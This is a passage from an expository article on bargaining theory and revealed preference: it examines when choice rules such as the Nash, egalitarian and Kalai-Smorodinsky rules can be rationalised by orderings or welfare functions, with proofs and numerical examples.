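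They prove that a strongly efficient and strictly individually rational rule has a rationalising ordering if and only if it satisfies both conditions. The "only if" direction is easy, because a rule that maximises an ordering satisfies Arrow's axiom, which implies both conditions.

The other direction follows the same proof. Completeness needs only efficiency. In the first step of the transitivity argument, the rule selects z from T, so by binary contraction it also selects z from H(y, z). It selects y from H(y, z) too, because y ≽ z, and by strong efficiency it selects nothing else. Binary expansion then implies that the rule also selects y from T. The same argument with x and y in place of y and z shows that it selects x from T, and by binary contraction it selects x from H(x, z).

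The last part of the proof divides in the same way. Binary contraction implies that every selected vector is top-ranked. To show that every top-ranked vector x is selected, let z be a vector that the rule selects from S. The rule selects z from H(x, z) by binary contraction, and since x ≽ z, it also selects x from H(x, z). It therefore selects x from S by binary expansion.

Xu and Yoshihara's survey describes the rationality requirements here as less stringent than those of rational choice theory. Each condition is weaker than the corresponding half of Arrow's axiom. But given strong efficiency and strict individual rationality, the pair of conditions and Arrow's axiom are each equivalent to rationalisation, and so to each other. The pair gives us a shorter test, because we only have to compare each feasible set with the two-vector hulls inside it.

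### What happens if we drop an assumption

In the discussion-paper version of the same article, Xu and Yoshihara (2012) give examples intended to show that the theorem needs each of its four assumptions.

Without binary expansion, a rule may not maximise any ordering. An example is the rule that selects every strongly efficient vector that gives everybody something. It selects both (4, 8) and (6, 6) from B. From the hull of (4, 8) and (7, 7), it selects (4, 8) but not (6, 6), because (7, 7) is better for both people than (6, 6). An ordering that explained the selection from B would have to rank (4, 8) and (6, 6) equally, so it could not explain why (4, 8) but not (6, 6) is selected from the larger set. The rule selects both from B because neither dominates the other, which does not imply that they are equally good.

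The lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which maximises the smallest normalised utility and settles ties by the next smallest, violates binary contraction. In the hull of (4, 9), (6, 5) and (12, 1), the normalised utilities of these points are (1/3, 1), (1/2, 5/9) and (1, 1/9), so the rule selects (6, 5). If we remove (12, 1), person 1's maximum falls to 6 and the normalised utilities of the first two points become (2/3, 1) and (1, 5/9), so the rule selects (4, 9) instead.

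This rule violates binary expansion if it keeps its ties, although Xu and Yoshihara state that it satisfies the axiom. It selects both (3, 12) and (6, 6) from their hull, where the normalised utilities are (1/2, 1) and (1, 1/2), but only (6, 6) when we add (9, 4). We can repair the example by breaking all remaining ties between two people in favour of person 1. The rule then never selects two vectors, so binary expansion never applies to it, but it still violates binary contraction.

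The example for strict individual rationality uses vectors that the two-vector test cannot compare. Let S contain every vector whose two utilities sum to at most 1, together with a spike along person 1's axis to (3, 0) and another along person 2's axis to (0, 2). The rule normally maximises the sum of utilities. If a one-sided vector, meaning one that gives one person everything, is tied for the largest sum, the rule selects only the one-sided vectors with that sum. The exception is when both individual maxima exceed every sum that the group can reach or approach while giving both people something. The rule then selects each person's best one-sided vector.

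From S, this rule selects (3, 0) and (0, 2) but not (2, 0). From the mirror image of S, it selects (0, 3) and (2, 0) but not (0, 2). No ordering can explain both choices, because it would have to rank (0, 2) both above and below (2, 0). Neither binary condition rules out this conflict, because the hull of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is not a feasible set. Arrow's full axiom does rule it out. If we shorten person 1's spike in S from 3 to 2, the axiom requires the rule to select only (0, 2), but the rule selects both (2, 0) and (0, 2).

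### Rules that select a single vector

Binary expansion applies only when a rule selects two vectors from a hull, so every single-valued rule satisfies it trivially. A single-valued rule that is strongly efficient and strictly individually rational therefore maximises an ordering exactly when it satisfies binary contraction.

The transitivity proof also becomes shorter. Suppose the rule selects x from H(x, y) and y from H(y, z), where x, y and z are distinct vectors. It cannot select z from H(x, y, z), because binary contraction would then require it to select z from H(y, z). It cannot select y either, because it would then have to select y from H(x, y). So it selects x, and by binary contraction it also selects x from H(x, z).

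Denicolò and Mariotti (2000), in *Nash Bargaining Theory, Nonconvex Problems and Social Welfare Orderings*, had already obtained a similar result with the full version of Nash's condition. On their domain, a single-valued, strongly efficient rule satisfies Nash's condition if and only if it maximises an ordering. They then used this ordering to characterise the Nash rule and related rules.

Their domain is larger and includes some finite feasible sets. The argument still applies because it requires only two properties of a domain. First, any two vectors x and y must have a smallest feasible set containing them, which lies inside every other feasible set containing both and has no strongly efficient members except x and y. Second, the union of two feasible sets must also be feasible. On comprehensive sets, the smallest set is H(x, y). If the domain includes finite sets, it can be just x, y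 and the disagreement point.

Xu and Yoshihara regard their single-valued result as a strengthening of Denicolò and Mariotti's because it uses a weaker condition on a smaller domain. A smaller domain weakens the assumption, since the rule could violate it on fewer pairs of sets, but it also means that the ordering has to fit fewer choices. An ordering that fits every choice from comprehensive sets may not fit the choices of an arbitrator who sometimes faces three indivisible settlements and cannot throw utility away.

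A single-valued rule selects only one vector from each hull, so its ordering can have no ties between positive vectors. For example, a version of the Nash rule for two people that breaks ties in person 1's favour ranks vectors by the product of the two utilities and then by person 1's utility. It therefore ranks (8, 4) above (4, 8), although they differ only in who gets which amount. Any single-valued, strongly efficient rule has to favour somebody in this way, and Ok and Zhou show that no such rule on all compact comprehensive sets is continuous.

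### When the selected vector is neither of the two

If we keep Arrow's full axiom, we can weaken strong efficiency and require only that at least one of the selected vectors is strongly efficient. The only strongly efficient vectors in H(x, y) are x and y, or just one of them if it dominates the other, so the rule still selects at least one of the two. Likewise, it selects at least one of x, y and z from H(x, y, z), and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Nakada and Nakamura build this weaker requirement into their definition of efficiency, which says that if a rule selects a vector, it must also select every feasible vector that gives nobody less.

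The maximin rule meets this requirement. From the hull of (4, 8) and (8, 3), it selects every vector in which person 1 has 4 and person 2 has between 4 and 8. These vectors include (4, 8) but not (8, 3), so the procedure correctly ranks (4, 8) higher.

The two binary conditions are not enough under this weaker form of efficiency. An earlier draft by Xu and Yoshihara (2011) uses the rule that selects every weakly efficient vector. We can restrict it to vectors that give everybody something, so that we relax only efficiency. The rule satisfies binary contraction, and it satisfies binary expansion trivially because it selects infinitely many vectors from every hull. But it selects (1, 2) and not (2, 1) from the hull of (3, 2), and does the reverse from the hull of (2, 3). No ordering fits both choices, so we have to check the full axiom when ties are this large.

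The egalitarian rule fails even the weaker requirement. From the hull of (4, 8) and (8, 3), it selects (4, 4), the highest feasible vector with equal utilities. Because the rule selects neither of the two original vectors, the procedure ranks neither above the other. It also doesn't rank (4, 8) equal to itself, because the rule selects only (4, 4) from the hull of (4, 8).

It would be a mistake to conclude that no ordering rationalises the rule. The egalitarian rule satisfies Arrow's axiom, because if the highest feasible equal vector survives when the set shrinks, it is still the highest. To write down an ordering, define the *excess* of a vector as the total amount by which people's utilities exceed the smallest one:

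e(x) = (x₁ − min x) + … + (xₙ − min x).

This ordering ranks vectors by their smallest utility, with higher being better, and breaks ties in favour of the vector with less excess. The vector (4, 8) has a minimum of 4 and an excess of 4, (8, 3) has a minimum of 3 and an excess of 5, and (4, 4) has a minimum of 4 and no excess. From best to worst, the order is therefore (4, 4), (4, 8), (8, 3).

This works for every feasible set. Let t be the largest value that the smallest utility takes in the set. By comprehensiveness, the vector that gives everybody t is also feasible. It has the highest possible minimum and no excess, while every other vector with the same minimum has some excess. So the ordering ranks it alone at the top, and it is the vector the egalitarian rule selects. The argument needs comprehensiveness. If (0, 0), (4, 8) and (8, 3) were the only options, the only equal vector would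 be (0, 0), which is not weakly efficient, so the egalitarian rule would select nothing. The ordering would still have a best vector, (4, 8).

The ordering ranks (4, 4) above (4, 8), although person 2 gets four more units in (4, 8) and person 1 gets the same in both. Every ordering that rationalises the egalitarian rule must rank (4, 4) strictly higher, because both vectors belong to the hull of (4, 8) and the rule selects only (4, 4) from it.

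The rule's choices leave other comparisons open. They cannot determine, for example, whether (4, 8) is better than (1, 1), because any feasible set that contains (4, 8) also contains (4, 4), and the rule chooses (4, 4) over both. An ordering that ranks equal vectors by their common utility and puts all unequal vectors below them also rationalises the egalitarian rule, but it places (1, 1) above (4, 8), even though (4, 8) gives both people more. The ordering based on excess at least ranks a vector higher when everybody gains, because the smallest utility then rises.

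Other rules behave like the egalitarian rule. Mariotti (2000), in *Collective choice functions on non-convex problems*, shows that the continuous, weakly efficient, single-valued rules on comprehensive sets that choose rationally are exactly the *monotone path* rules. Such a rule fixes a rising path from the origin and selects the last feasible point on it. The egalitarian rule uses the path of equal utilities. A path that always gives person 1 twice as much as person 2 leads to (6, 3) in the comprehensive hull of (4, 8) and (8, 3), which again is neither corner.

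If we also require anonymity, only the egalitarian rule remains. For any feasible set S, the union of S with all the sets obtained from it by swapping people is symmetric. An anonymous rule that selects a single vector must give everybody the same utility in this union, and weak efficiency makes it select the highest equal vector. Swapping people does not change an equal vector, so that vector is also in S, and Nash's condition requires the rule to select it from S. An arbitrator who wants a single, impartial answer to every problem, with all the answers fitting one ordering, must therefore accept an ordering that ranks (4, 4) above (4, 8).

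## What changes when every feasible set is convex

If people can use lotteries, every feasible set is convex, and we can no longer compare x and y by what a rule selects from their comprehensive hull H(x, y). The smallest feasible set containing x and y now includes the line segment between them and everything below it. We call this larger set K(x, y).

The set K((4, 8), (8, 4)) contains the midpoint (6, 6). The Nash rule selects it because the product of its coordinates is 36, compared with 32 at each corner. Any convex set containing both corners also contains (6, 6), so the Nash rule never selects one corner when the other is available. Its choices show that (6, 6) is better than both corners, but not how the corners compare with each other.

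### Comparing vectors through chains of choices

A single-valued rule *directly reveals* x over a different vector y if it selects x from some feasible set that also contains y. K(x, y) lies inside every convex feasible set that contains both vectors. So a rule that satisfies Nash's independence condition directly reveals x over y exactly when it selects x from K(x, y).

With two people, the Nash rule does this when the product of utilities does not start to rise as we move from x towards y, which means that

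y₁/x₁ + y₂/x₂ ≤ 2.

The rule directly reveals (4, 8) over (5, 6), since 5/4 + 6/8 = 2, and (5, 6) over (8, 2), since 8/5 + 2/6 is about 1.93. It does not directly reveal (4, 8) over (8, 2), since 8/4 + 2/8 = 2.25, which is more than 2. It selects (4⅔, 7), a vector between the two, from K((4, 8), (8, 2)). But any transitive ranking that fits the first two choices must put (4, 8) above (8, 2).

Longer chains connect any two positive vectors with different products. Each step can raise one person's utility by a small fraction ε and lower the other's by the same fraction, which reduces the product by a fraction ε². Halving ε roughly doubles the number of steps but quarters the loss from each, so we can make the total loss as small as we like.

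Chains cannot rank two points with equal products, because every step lowers the product. Peters and Wakker give the example of (1, 2) and (2, 1), which no chain connects in either direction. An ordering by products that breaks every tie in favour of person 1 therefore fits the Nash rule's choices from convex sets as well as the plain ordering does.

Economists use two axioms to test whether such comparisons are consistent:

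- The *weak axiom of revealed preference*: the rule never directly reveals both x over y and y over x.
- The *strong axiom of revealed preference*: no chain of direct revelations, however long, leads back to the vector where it started.

A single-valued rule has a rationalising ordering if and only if it satisfies the strong axiom. A cycle would force an ordering to rank some vector above itself. If there are no cycles, the chains give a consistent but incomplete ranking, and a standard theorem of set theory lets us fill in the missing comparisons without creating a cycle.

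### What Nash's condition guarantees

Peters and Wakker's 1991 paper studies single-valued rules on all non-empty, compact, convex sets of positive utility vectors. The sets need not be comprehensive, but this matters little if the rule is strongly efficient and satisfies Nash's condition, because it then selects the same vector from any two sets with the same strongly efficient vectors. The paper also extends its results to sets that include zero utilities, provided each set contains a positive vector and the rule always selects one.

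The first theorem in the paper is that a rule on this domain maximises *some* pairwise ranking if and only if it satisfies Nash's condition. The "if" part depends on the intersection of two convex sets being convex. Suppose a rule selects (5, 2) from the set where 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 12, and (2, 5) from the set where x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 12. Both sets contain both vectors, so the choices violate the weak axiom. Neither set contains the other, so we cannot apply Nash's condition to them directly. But their intersection is also a feasible set, and it contains both vectors. Nash's condition would require the rule to select both (5, 2) and (2, 5) from the intersection, which a single-valued rule cannot do.

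Nash's condition therefore implies the weak axiom, which is enough to construct a pairwise ranking that the rule maximises. Let x rank at least as high as y if the two are equal or the rule directly reveals x over y. The selected vector then ranks at least as high as every vector in the feasible set, and by the weak axiom no other vector in the set ranks at least as high as it.

Peters and Wakker use the theorem to interpret Nash's defence of his condition, in which he called the agreement to choose x from the smaller set less restrictive. On their reading, it is less restrictive because people choosing from a smaller set have to agree that x is better than fewer alternatives. This makes sense of the remark, but it also shows that the defence treats the bargainers as a single decision-maker with group preferences between pairs of settlements.

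The pairwise ranking need not be transitive. The proof of transitivity for comprehensive sets that need not be convex used H(x, y, z), from which a strongly efficient rule must select x, y or z. The convex set K(x, y, z) contains many other efficient vectors, and the rule may select one of those.

### Why two people cannot produce a cycle of three

With two people, a strongly efficient rule that satisfies Nash's condition still cannot produce a cycle of three vectors. Peters and Wakker prove this by checking the possible positions of the vectors, but a shorter argument exists. Suppose the rule directly reveals a over b, b over c and c over a, and let K(a, b, c) be the smallest convex feasible set containing all three.

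1. Suppose one vector lies in the hull of the other two, say c in K(a, b). The rule selects a from K(a, b), so it directly reveals a over c. This contradicts the weak axiom, because it also reveals c over a. The same argument works for a and b.
2. Otherwise, the efficient frontier of K(a, b, c) consists of two line segments. One joins the leftmost vector to the middle one, and the other joins the middle one to the rightmost. The rule must select a vector on one of these segments.
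3. By Nash's condition, the rule selects the same vector from the hull of that segment's two endpoints. The cycle already tells us that this selection is one of the endpoints. So the rule selects a, b or c from K(a, b, c).
4. Whichever it selects, the cycle contains another vector that the rule reveals over it, which again contradicts the weak axiom.

The third step works because a cycle of three includes a direct comparison between every pair. In a cycle of four, two pairs have no direct comparison, and Peters and Wakker construct a two-person rule with the cycle

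(9, 1) over (4, 8) over (8, 4) over (1, 9) over (9, 1).

The four vectors, from left to right, are (1, 9), (4, 8), (8, 4) and (9, 1). When the feasible set is the convex hull of all four, the rule must select a point strictly between (1, 9) and (4, 8) or strictly between (8, 4) and (9, 1), because those are the pairs not compared in the cycle.

The rule in this example is discontinuous, and continuity would exclude the cycle. Suppose a continuous rule selects (9, 1) from K((9, 1), (4, 8)). Now move the far endpoint of the feasible frontier from (4, 8) to (1, 12.2), along the line through (9, 1) and (4, 8). If the selection moves away from (9, 1), Nash's condition implies that it ends up beyond (4, 8), and by continuity it must pass through (4, 8) on the way. The rule would then select (4, 8) from a set that contains (9, 1), which violates the weak axiom. So the rule still selects (9, 1) when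 the endpoint reaches (1, 12.2). The feasible set now includes (1, 9), so the rule reveals (9, 1) preferred to (1, 9), and the cycle's last step is impossible.

Peters and Wakker extend this reasoning to cycles of every length. They prove that, for two people, strong efficiency, Nash's condition and *Pareto continuity* together imply the strong axiom. Pareto continuity is the only continuity assumption they need, and it requires the selections to converge when both the feasible sets and their efficient frontiers converge.

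### A cyclic rule for three people

With three people, the hull of three vectors can have a triangle as its frontier. A rule can select one corner from each edge but a point in the middle from the full triangle, so the argument for two people fails at the second step.

Peters and Wakker's example is a rule that tries to give everybody at least 1:

- If the group can give everybody more than 1, the rule maximises (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1)(x₃ − 1) among vectors that give everybody at least 1.
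- If the group cannot give everybody at least 1, the rule maximises x₁x₂x₃.
- In the remaining cases, convexity implies that some person gets exactly 1 in every feasible vector that gives everybody at least 1. Among these vectors, the rule selects an efficient one that is best for person 3 if person 1 is the one held to 1, for person 1 if it is person 2, and for person 2 if it is person 3.

The rule is strongly efficient and satisfies Nash's condition. Now consider its choices from three hulls:

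| Feasible set | Person held to 1 | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| K((2, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2)) | 2 | (2, 1, 1) |
| K((1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 1)) | 1 | (1, 1, 2) |
| K((1, 2, 1), (2, 1, 1)) | 3 | (1, 2, 1) |

So (2, 1, 1) is revealed preferred to (1, 1, 2), (1, 1, 2) to (1, 2, 1), and (1, 2, 1) to (2, 1, 1). No ordering fits these choices. Yet they don't violate Nash's condition, because the rule selects (4/3, 4/3, 4/3) from the hull of all three vectors, and that point lies in none of the three smaller sets.

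The conflict would appear if the group could not use lotteries. A strongly efficient rule must select one of the three vectors from their comprehensive hull H, but it must then select a different one when the set shrinks to the hull of that vector and one of the others. We therefore cannot extend this rule to non-convex sets without giving up strong efficiency or Nash's condition. Nash's condition is more demanding on the larger domain because it applies to more pairs of sets.

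This rule is discontinuous too. If we let person 2 have slightly more than 1 in the first hull, the selection jumps from (2, 1, 1) to a vector near (1.5, 1, 1.5). But continuity does not save the result for three people, as Peters and Wakker show by adapting an example that the economist David Gale published in 1960. Their second rule selects the vector x that maximises a weighted sum of utilities in the feasible set, where the weights depend on x itself:

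- person 1's weight is 9x₁ + 12x₂ + 16x₃
- person 2's weight is 16x₁ + 9x₂ + 12x₃
- person 3's weight is 12x₁ + 16x₂ + 9x₃.

Exactly one vector in each set meets this description. The rule is strongly efficient and continuous, and it satisfies Nash's condition because a vector that maximises a weighted sum in a set still maximises it in any subset that contains the vector. But the weights vary between vectors in a way that produces a cycle. With the paper's utilities multiplied by 1,000 for readability, the rule reveals (1000, 1, 1) over (600, 1, 300), (600, 1, 300) over (300, 1, 600), and (300, 1, 600) over (1, 1, 1000). Repeating these steps with the people's roles rotated leads from (1, 1, 1000) to (1, 1000, 1), and then back to (1000, 1, 1), completing a cycle of nine choices.

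For a smooth rule, the difference between two people and three has a rough geometric explanation. With two people, each vector x has a line through it, and the rule selects x when the feasible set lies on or below that line. We can draw curves that follow the slopes of these lines everywhere, and the curves serve as contours of a welfare function. With three people, each vector has a plane through it, and even if the planes vary smoothly, there may be no surfaces that follow them everywhere.

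*A Revealed Preference Analysis of Solutions to Simple Allocation Problems* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives an easier continuous example on a narrower domain, where an authority divides a fixed amount among people who each have a cap. Suppose there are 9 units and three people. The rule gives each person 3 if the caps allow it. If only person 1's cap is below 3, say at 1, persons 1 and 2 each get 1 and person 3 gets the remaining 7, so the rule selects (1, 1, 7). The roles rotate when someone else has the low cap, giving (7, 1, 1) for person 2 and (1, 7, 1) for person 3. These three selections form a cycle.

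When person 1's cap falls from 9 to 1, person 2 loses two units and person 3 gains four, although neither of their caps has changed. Kıbrıs proves that if changing one person's cap never makes one other person gain while another loses, Nash's condition implies the strong axiom on that domain for any number of people. This requirement is weaker than the similar solidarity condition that some authors use to defend Nash's condition, because it does not apply to the person whose cap changes. Kıbrıs knew of no comparable result for other domains.

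### When the rule maximises a function

Peters and Wakker's main theorem concerns rules that are single-valued, strongly efficient and continuous. Such a rule maximises a real-valued function

- for two people, if and only if it satisfies Nash's condition
- for three or more people, if and only if it satisfies the strong axiom.

The function must increase whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. It must also be strictly quasi-concave, so a mixture of two different vectors has a higher value than the worse of the two. Conversely, any rule that maximises a function with these two properties is strongly efficient and continuous and satisfies the strong axiom. The product of utilities has both properties on positive vectors. The sum is not strictly quasi-concave, because it has the same value at every mixture of (4, 8) and (8, 4). The utilitarian rule can therefore select more than one vector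 from a convex set.

The egalitarian rule also falls outside the theorem, because it is only weakly efficient. It selects (4, 4) from the rectangle K((4, 8), (4, 4)), where (4, 8) is also feasible. Sánchez Antón (1996), in *Rationality of bargaining solutions*, proves a two-person theorem that covers this rule. If a single-valued rule satisfies Nash's condition, weak efficiency and Pareto continuity, a complete and transitive ordering rationalises it. This result applies to the Nash and egalitarian rules, the other monotone path rules and the lexicographic extensions of these rules.

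Pareto continuity permits some discontinuous rules. Consider the rule that selects the strongly efficient vector with the most utility for person 1. It selects (4.01, 1) from K((4, 8), (4.01, 1)), and keeps selecting the second corner as that corner's first coordinate falls towards 4. At 4 it switches to (4, 8). Pareto continuity permits this switch because the efficient frontier also changes abruptly at 4, from a steep line to a single vector.

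Sánchez Antón also replaces Pareto continuity with monotonicity assumptions, which restrict how people's utilities may change when the feasible set expands, and obtains a result similar to the one in Walter Bossert's 1994 paper *Rational choice and two-person bargaining solutions*. Bossert's theorem also shows that the Nash rule is rational for two people, but Sánchez Antón notes that neither it nor Peters and Wakker's theorem covers several other well-known rules. The *Journal of Mathematical Economics* published its version of Sánchez Antón's paper in 2000.

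For larger groups, we can also obtain a function by relating the choices of groups of different sizes. Peters and Wakker cite a 1987 theorem by Terje Lensberg about *multilateral stability*. Suppose some members of a group leave with the utilities they have agreed on. The rule is stable if the others keep their part of the settlement when they choose from what remains feasible for them. A strongly efficient, continuous rule for groups of every size is stable in this sense if and only if it maximises a strictly quasi-concave function that is a sum of separate terms, one for each person. With such a function, the value of one person's gain cannot depend on how much the others have, except through a transformation of the total.

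### The parallel with consumer demand

The two axioms come from consumer theory. There, a shopper takes the place of the group, quantities of goods replace people's utilities, and the feasible set is the *budget set*, which contains every basket the shopper can afford at given prices. Strong efficiency means the shopper spends the whole budget.

Peters and Wakker (1996) trace the history of the question. Ville in 1946 and Houthakker in 1950 showed that the strong axiom is necessary and sufficient for a ranking to explain demand. In 1958 Rose proved that the weak axiom implies the strong one when there are two goods, and in 1960 Gale gave an example with three goods in which it does not. Peters and Wakker (1994), in *WARP does not imply SARP for more than two commodities*, constructed examples for four or more goods.

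The boundary therefore falls between two and three in both theories, but Nash's condition is less useful for ordinary budgets. The sets given by 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 12 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 12 are both possible budget sets, but their intersection has a kink, so it is not. A shopper who buys (5, 2) from the first and (2, 5) from the second violates the weak axiom without violating Nash's condition. In bargaining, the intersection is also a possible problem, so the two conditions are equivalent.

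The larger domain also makes cycles easier to construct in one respect. Rose's result for two goods and ordinary budgets does not need continuity, but Peters and Wakker's cycle of four shows that continuity is needed in two-person bargaining. The nine regions in their example let the rule treat particular vectors differently, and a straight budget line would always pass through the better regions.

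For instance, a budget line through (4, 8) and (8, 4) extends to both axes and so passes through (3, 9), which their rule ranks above those two points.

### Checking a rule on convex sets

If we have a rule's formula, we can check it in this order:

1. Confirm that the rule always selects a single vector and that the vector is strongly efficient. For two people, weak efficiency is enough to obtain an ordering.
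2. Look for a violation of Nash's condition. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects (6, 4) from the triangle with corners (0, 0), (12, 0) and (0, 8). If we remove every vector that gives person 1 more than 6, it selects (4, 5⅓) instead, although (6, 4) is still feasible. No ordering rationalises it, and we can stop.
3. For two people, check Pareto continuity. If it holds, the rule has a rationalising ordering. If the rule is strongly efficient and fully continuous, it also maximises a function.
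4. For three or more people, look for a function or an ordering that the rule maximises, or prove the strong axiom directly. It is not enough to rule out short cycles. Peters and Wakker report that no fixed limit on length will do, because a rule can avoid every cycle up to that limit and still have a longer one.

If we have only a record of settlements and the feasible sets they came from, we can draw an arrow from each selected vector to every other selected vector that was feasible at the time. If the arrows form a loop, no ordering rationalises a single-valued rule that made these choices. If there is no loop, some ordering fits the record, but the next choice may still create a loop. No ordering fits all three choices in the table above, although any two of them fit some ordering.

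A loop is weaker evidence against an ordering if the arbitrator's rule allows ties and the record shows only the adopted settlement. A utilitarian could choose (4, 8) from the triangle where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 12, then (8, 4) from a slightly smaller set, with both vectors feasible in both sets. Each vector is chosen over the other, which creates a loop, but both have the highest available sum. To refute the ordering, we would need to know that the arbitrator considered the rejected vector worse.

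A record without loops can still be inconsistent with continuity and the other conditions taken together. Suppose an arbitrator between two people selects (4, 8) from K((4, 8), (5, 6)) and (7, 2) from K((4, 8), (7, 2)). An ordering that ranks (7, 2) first, (4, 8) second and (5, 6) third fits both choices. All three vectors lie on one line, with (5, 6) between the other two. If we slide the far endpoint from (5, 6) to (7, 2), a continuous, strongly efficient rule has to select (5, 6) at some point, while (4, 8) is still available. Nash's condition would then require the rule to select (5, 6) from the first set too, but the arbitrator selected (4, 8) there. So no continuous, strongly efficient rule that satisfies Nash's condition could have produced both settlements.

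## When the ordering can be written as a numerical welfare function

The product of utilities is a welfare function that represents the Nash rule's ordering. Arrow's axiom by itself guarantees only an ordering, and some orderings cannot be represented by any function, however complicated.

### Leximin has no welfare function

*Leximin* compares the utilities of the worst-off people in two vectors, who may be different people, and ranks the vector with the higher utility first. If the utilities are equal, it compares the next worst-off, and so on. Endriss (2008), in *Social Welfare Orderings*, gives the example of two four-person vectors with utilities, in increasing order, of (0, 6, 20, 29) and (0, 6, 24, 25). The two lowest utilities are the same in both, and the third is higher in the second vector, so the second vector ranks higher.

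The rule that selects the top vectors in this ordering is strongly efficient and anonymous, and it satisfies Arrow's axiom because it maximises an ordering. But no function represents the ordering, even for two people. Endriss's proof, which follows a 1988 book by the economist Hervé Moulin, supposes that some function W represents leximin and derives a contradiction:

1. For every number t from 1 to 2, leximin ranks (t, 4) above (t, 3). So W must jump up by some positive amount between these two vectors.
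2. If s is less than t, leximin ranks (s, 4) below (t, 3), because the worst-off person has more in the second vector. The jump at s therefore ends before the jump at t begins.
3. For some whole number n, infinitely many of these jumps have a size of at least 1/n. Otherwise we could list every number from 1 to 2, starting with the finitely many whose jumps are at least 1, then those whose jumps are at least 1/2, and so on. No list can contain every number in an interval.
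4. Infinitely many separate jumps of at least 1/n add up to more than any finite amount. But they all have to fit between W(1, 3) and W(2, 4), which are a fixed distance apart.

The proof depends on utility varying continuously. If two people's utilities could only be whole numbers from 0 to 100, we could represent leximin by multiplying the smaller utility by 101 and adding the larger.

### Continuity of orderings and rules

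Leximin ranks (4.1, 5), (4.01, 5), (4.001, 5) and so on above (4, 8), but it ranks the limit of this sequence, (4, 5), below (4, 8). Leximin is therefore not *continuous*. With a continuous ordering, if every vector in a convergent sequence is at least as good as x, so is the limit, and if x is at least as good as every vector in the sequence, it is at least as good as the limit.

There is a matching condition for choice rules. *Continuity* of a multi-valued rule requires that:

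If the sets S₁, S₂, … converge to S, the rule selects xₖ from each Sₖ, and the vectors xₖ converge to x, then the rule selects x from S.

Here, the sets Sₖ converge to S when the Hausdorff distance between Sₖ and S shrinks to zero. The Hausdorff distance is the greatest distance from any vector in either set to the nearest vector in the other. Economists also call the condition upper hemicontinuity.

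The leximin rule violates it. The rule selects (4.1, 5) from the hull H((4, 8), (4.1, 5)), (4.01, 5) from H((4, 8), (4.01, 5)), and so on. These selected points converge to (4, 5), but the hulls converge to the hull of (4, 8) alone, from which the rule selects (4, 8). Nakamura shows that leximin applied to normalised utilities fails in the same way.

Continuity allows extra vectors to join the selection at the limit. The Nash rule selects only (8, 4.1) from H((4, 8), (8, 4.1)), because the product 8 × 4.1 = 32.8 is greater than 4 × 8 = 32. As the second coordinate of (8, 4.1) falls to 4, the two products become equal and the rule selects both corners. A version of the rule that broke the tie in favour of person 2 would select only (4, 8) at the limit, which violates continuity.

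Nakada and Nakamura prove that if a rule is continuous, so is the ordering we construct from its choices between pairs of vectors. Suppose x is at least as good as each of z₁, z₂, …, and these vectors converge to z. Then the rule selects x from every H(x, zₖ). These hulls converge to H(x, z), and by continuity the rule selects x from H(x, z) too. So x is at least as good as z. The argument for vectors at least as good as x is similar.

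### Constructing the function

If the ordering is continuous, we can measure how good a vector is by finding an equal distribution that is exactly as good. Let E(g) be the vector that gives everybody g. If x and E(g) are tied, we set W(x) = g.

Under the Nash ordering, (g, g) is tied with (4, 8) when g² = 32. So W(4, 8) = √32, and (4, 8) is as good as giving each person a utility of √32, or about 5.66. At the other corners of A, W(6, 6) = 6 and W(12, 1) = √12, or about 3.46. For n people, W is the nth root of the product of utilities.

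We can find these values without knowing the arbitrator's formula. An arbitrator who uses the Nash rule selects (4, 8) over (5, 5) but selects (6, 6) over (4, 8), so the value of (4, 8) lies between 5 and 6. They also select (4, 8) over (5.5, 5.5), which narrows the range to between 5.5 and 6. Each further comparison at the midpoint halves the range again.

This search could fail if the arbitrator's choice switched from x to E(g) without a tie in between. Nakamura uses continuity to rule this out in a version of the construction for normalised utilities, and the same argument works here. Suppose the rule satisfies Arrow's axiom and continuity, every vector it selects is weakly efficient, and at least one is strongly efficient. Let x give everybody positive utility.

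1. For every positive g, the rule selects x or E(g), or both, from H(x, E(g)). Let L be the set of values of g for which it selects x, and U the set for which it selects E(g). Every positive g is in L or U.
2. Neither set is empty. L contains the smallest utility in x, because x gives nobody less than that amount. U contains the largest utility in x, because nobody has more than that in x.
3. Both sets contain their limits. If values in L converge to a positive g, the corresponding hulls converge to H(x, E(g)). The rule selects x from each of them, so by continuity it selects x from the limit. The same reasoning applies to U.
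4. Two non-empty sets that contain their limits and together cover an unbroken interval must overlap. At a value of g in both sets, the rule selects both x and E(g), so they are tied.

There is only one such g, because giving everybody more is strictly better. For leximin and the vector (4, 8), L contains every g up to 4 and U contains every g above 4. U therefore includes 4.1, 4.01 and 4.001 but not their limit, 4, and no equal distribution is exactly as good as (4, 8).

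W represents the ordering because x is tied with E(W(x)) and y with E(W(y)), so x is at least as good as y exactly when W(x) ≥ W(y). W is also continuous. Suppose some vectors xₖ converged to x with W(xₖ) > W(x) + ε for every k and some positive ε. The rule would select each xₖ from the hull of xₖ and E(W(x) + ε), so by continuity it would select x from the hull of x and E(W(x) + ε). This is impossible because E(W(x) + ε) is strictly better than x. A similar argument shows that W(xₖ) cannot be below W(x) − ε for every k.

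The sizes of these numbers have limited meaning. The product of utilities represents the same ordering as its square root, so we can't infer from the rule's choices whether the step from 5.66 to 6 is large or small. The values also depend on the units of utility. If we double person 1's utilities, (4, 8) becomes (8, 8) and its value rises from 5.66 to 8.

Continuity is sufficient for a welfare function but not necessary. Suppose a planner's welfare function is the sum of utilities, plus a bonus of 1 if everybody has at least 1. From the hull of (3, 2.5) and (0.99, 5), the planner selects (3, 2.5), which scores 6.5 against 5.99. If 0.99 rises to 1, the other corner scores 7 and the planner switches to it, although the two scores were never equal. A poverty line can have this effect. An arbitrator whose choices violate continuity may therefore still have a welfare function.

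### Why a single-valued rule has to jump

The construction needs a rule that can select two vectors at once. Ok and Zhou prove that no single-valued, strongly efficient rule on all compact comprehensive sets is continuous. An example with two people and a set with two peaks is enough to show why.

Such a rule must select one of the corners of H((4, 8), (8, 4)). Suppose it selects (8, 4), and we move that corner steadily left to (4, 4) while leaving (4, 8) where it is. The only strongly efficient vector is then (4, 8), so the rule must select it. The selection is one of the two corners throughout, and person 2 gets 4 at one and 8 at the other, so person 2's utility must jump from 4 to 8 at some point even though the feasible set changes continuously. If the rule selects (4, 8) at the start, we lower that corner instead.

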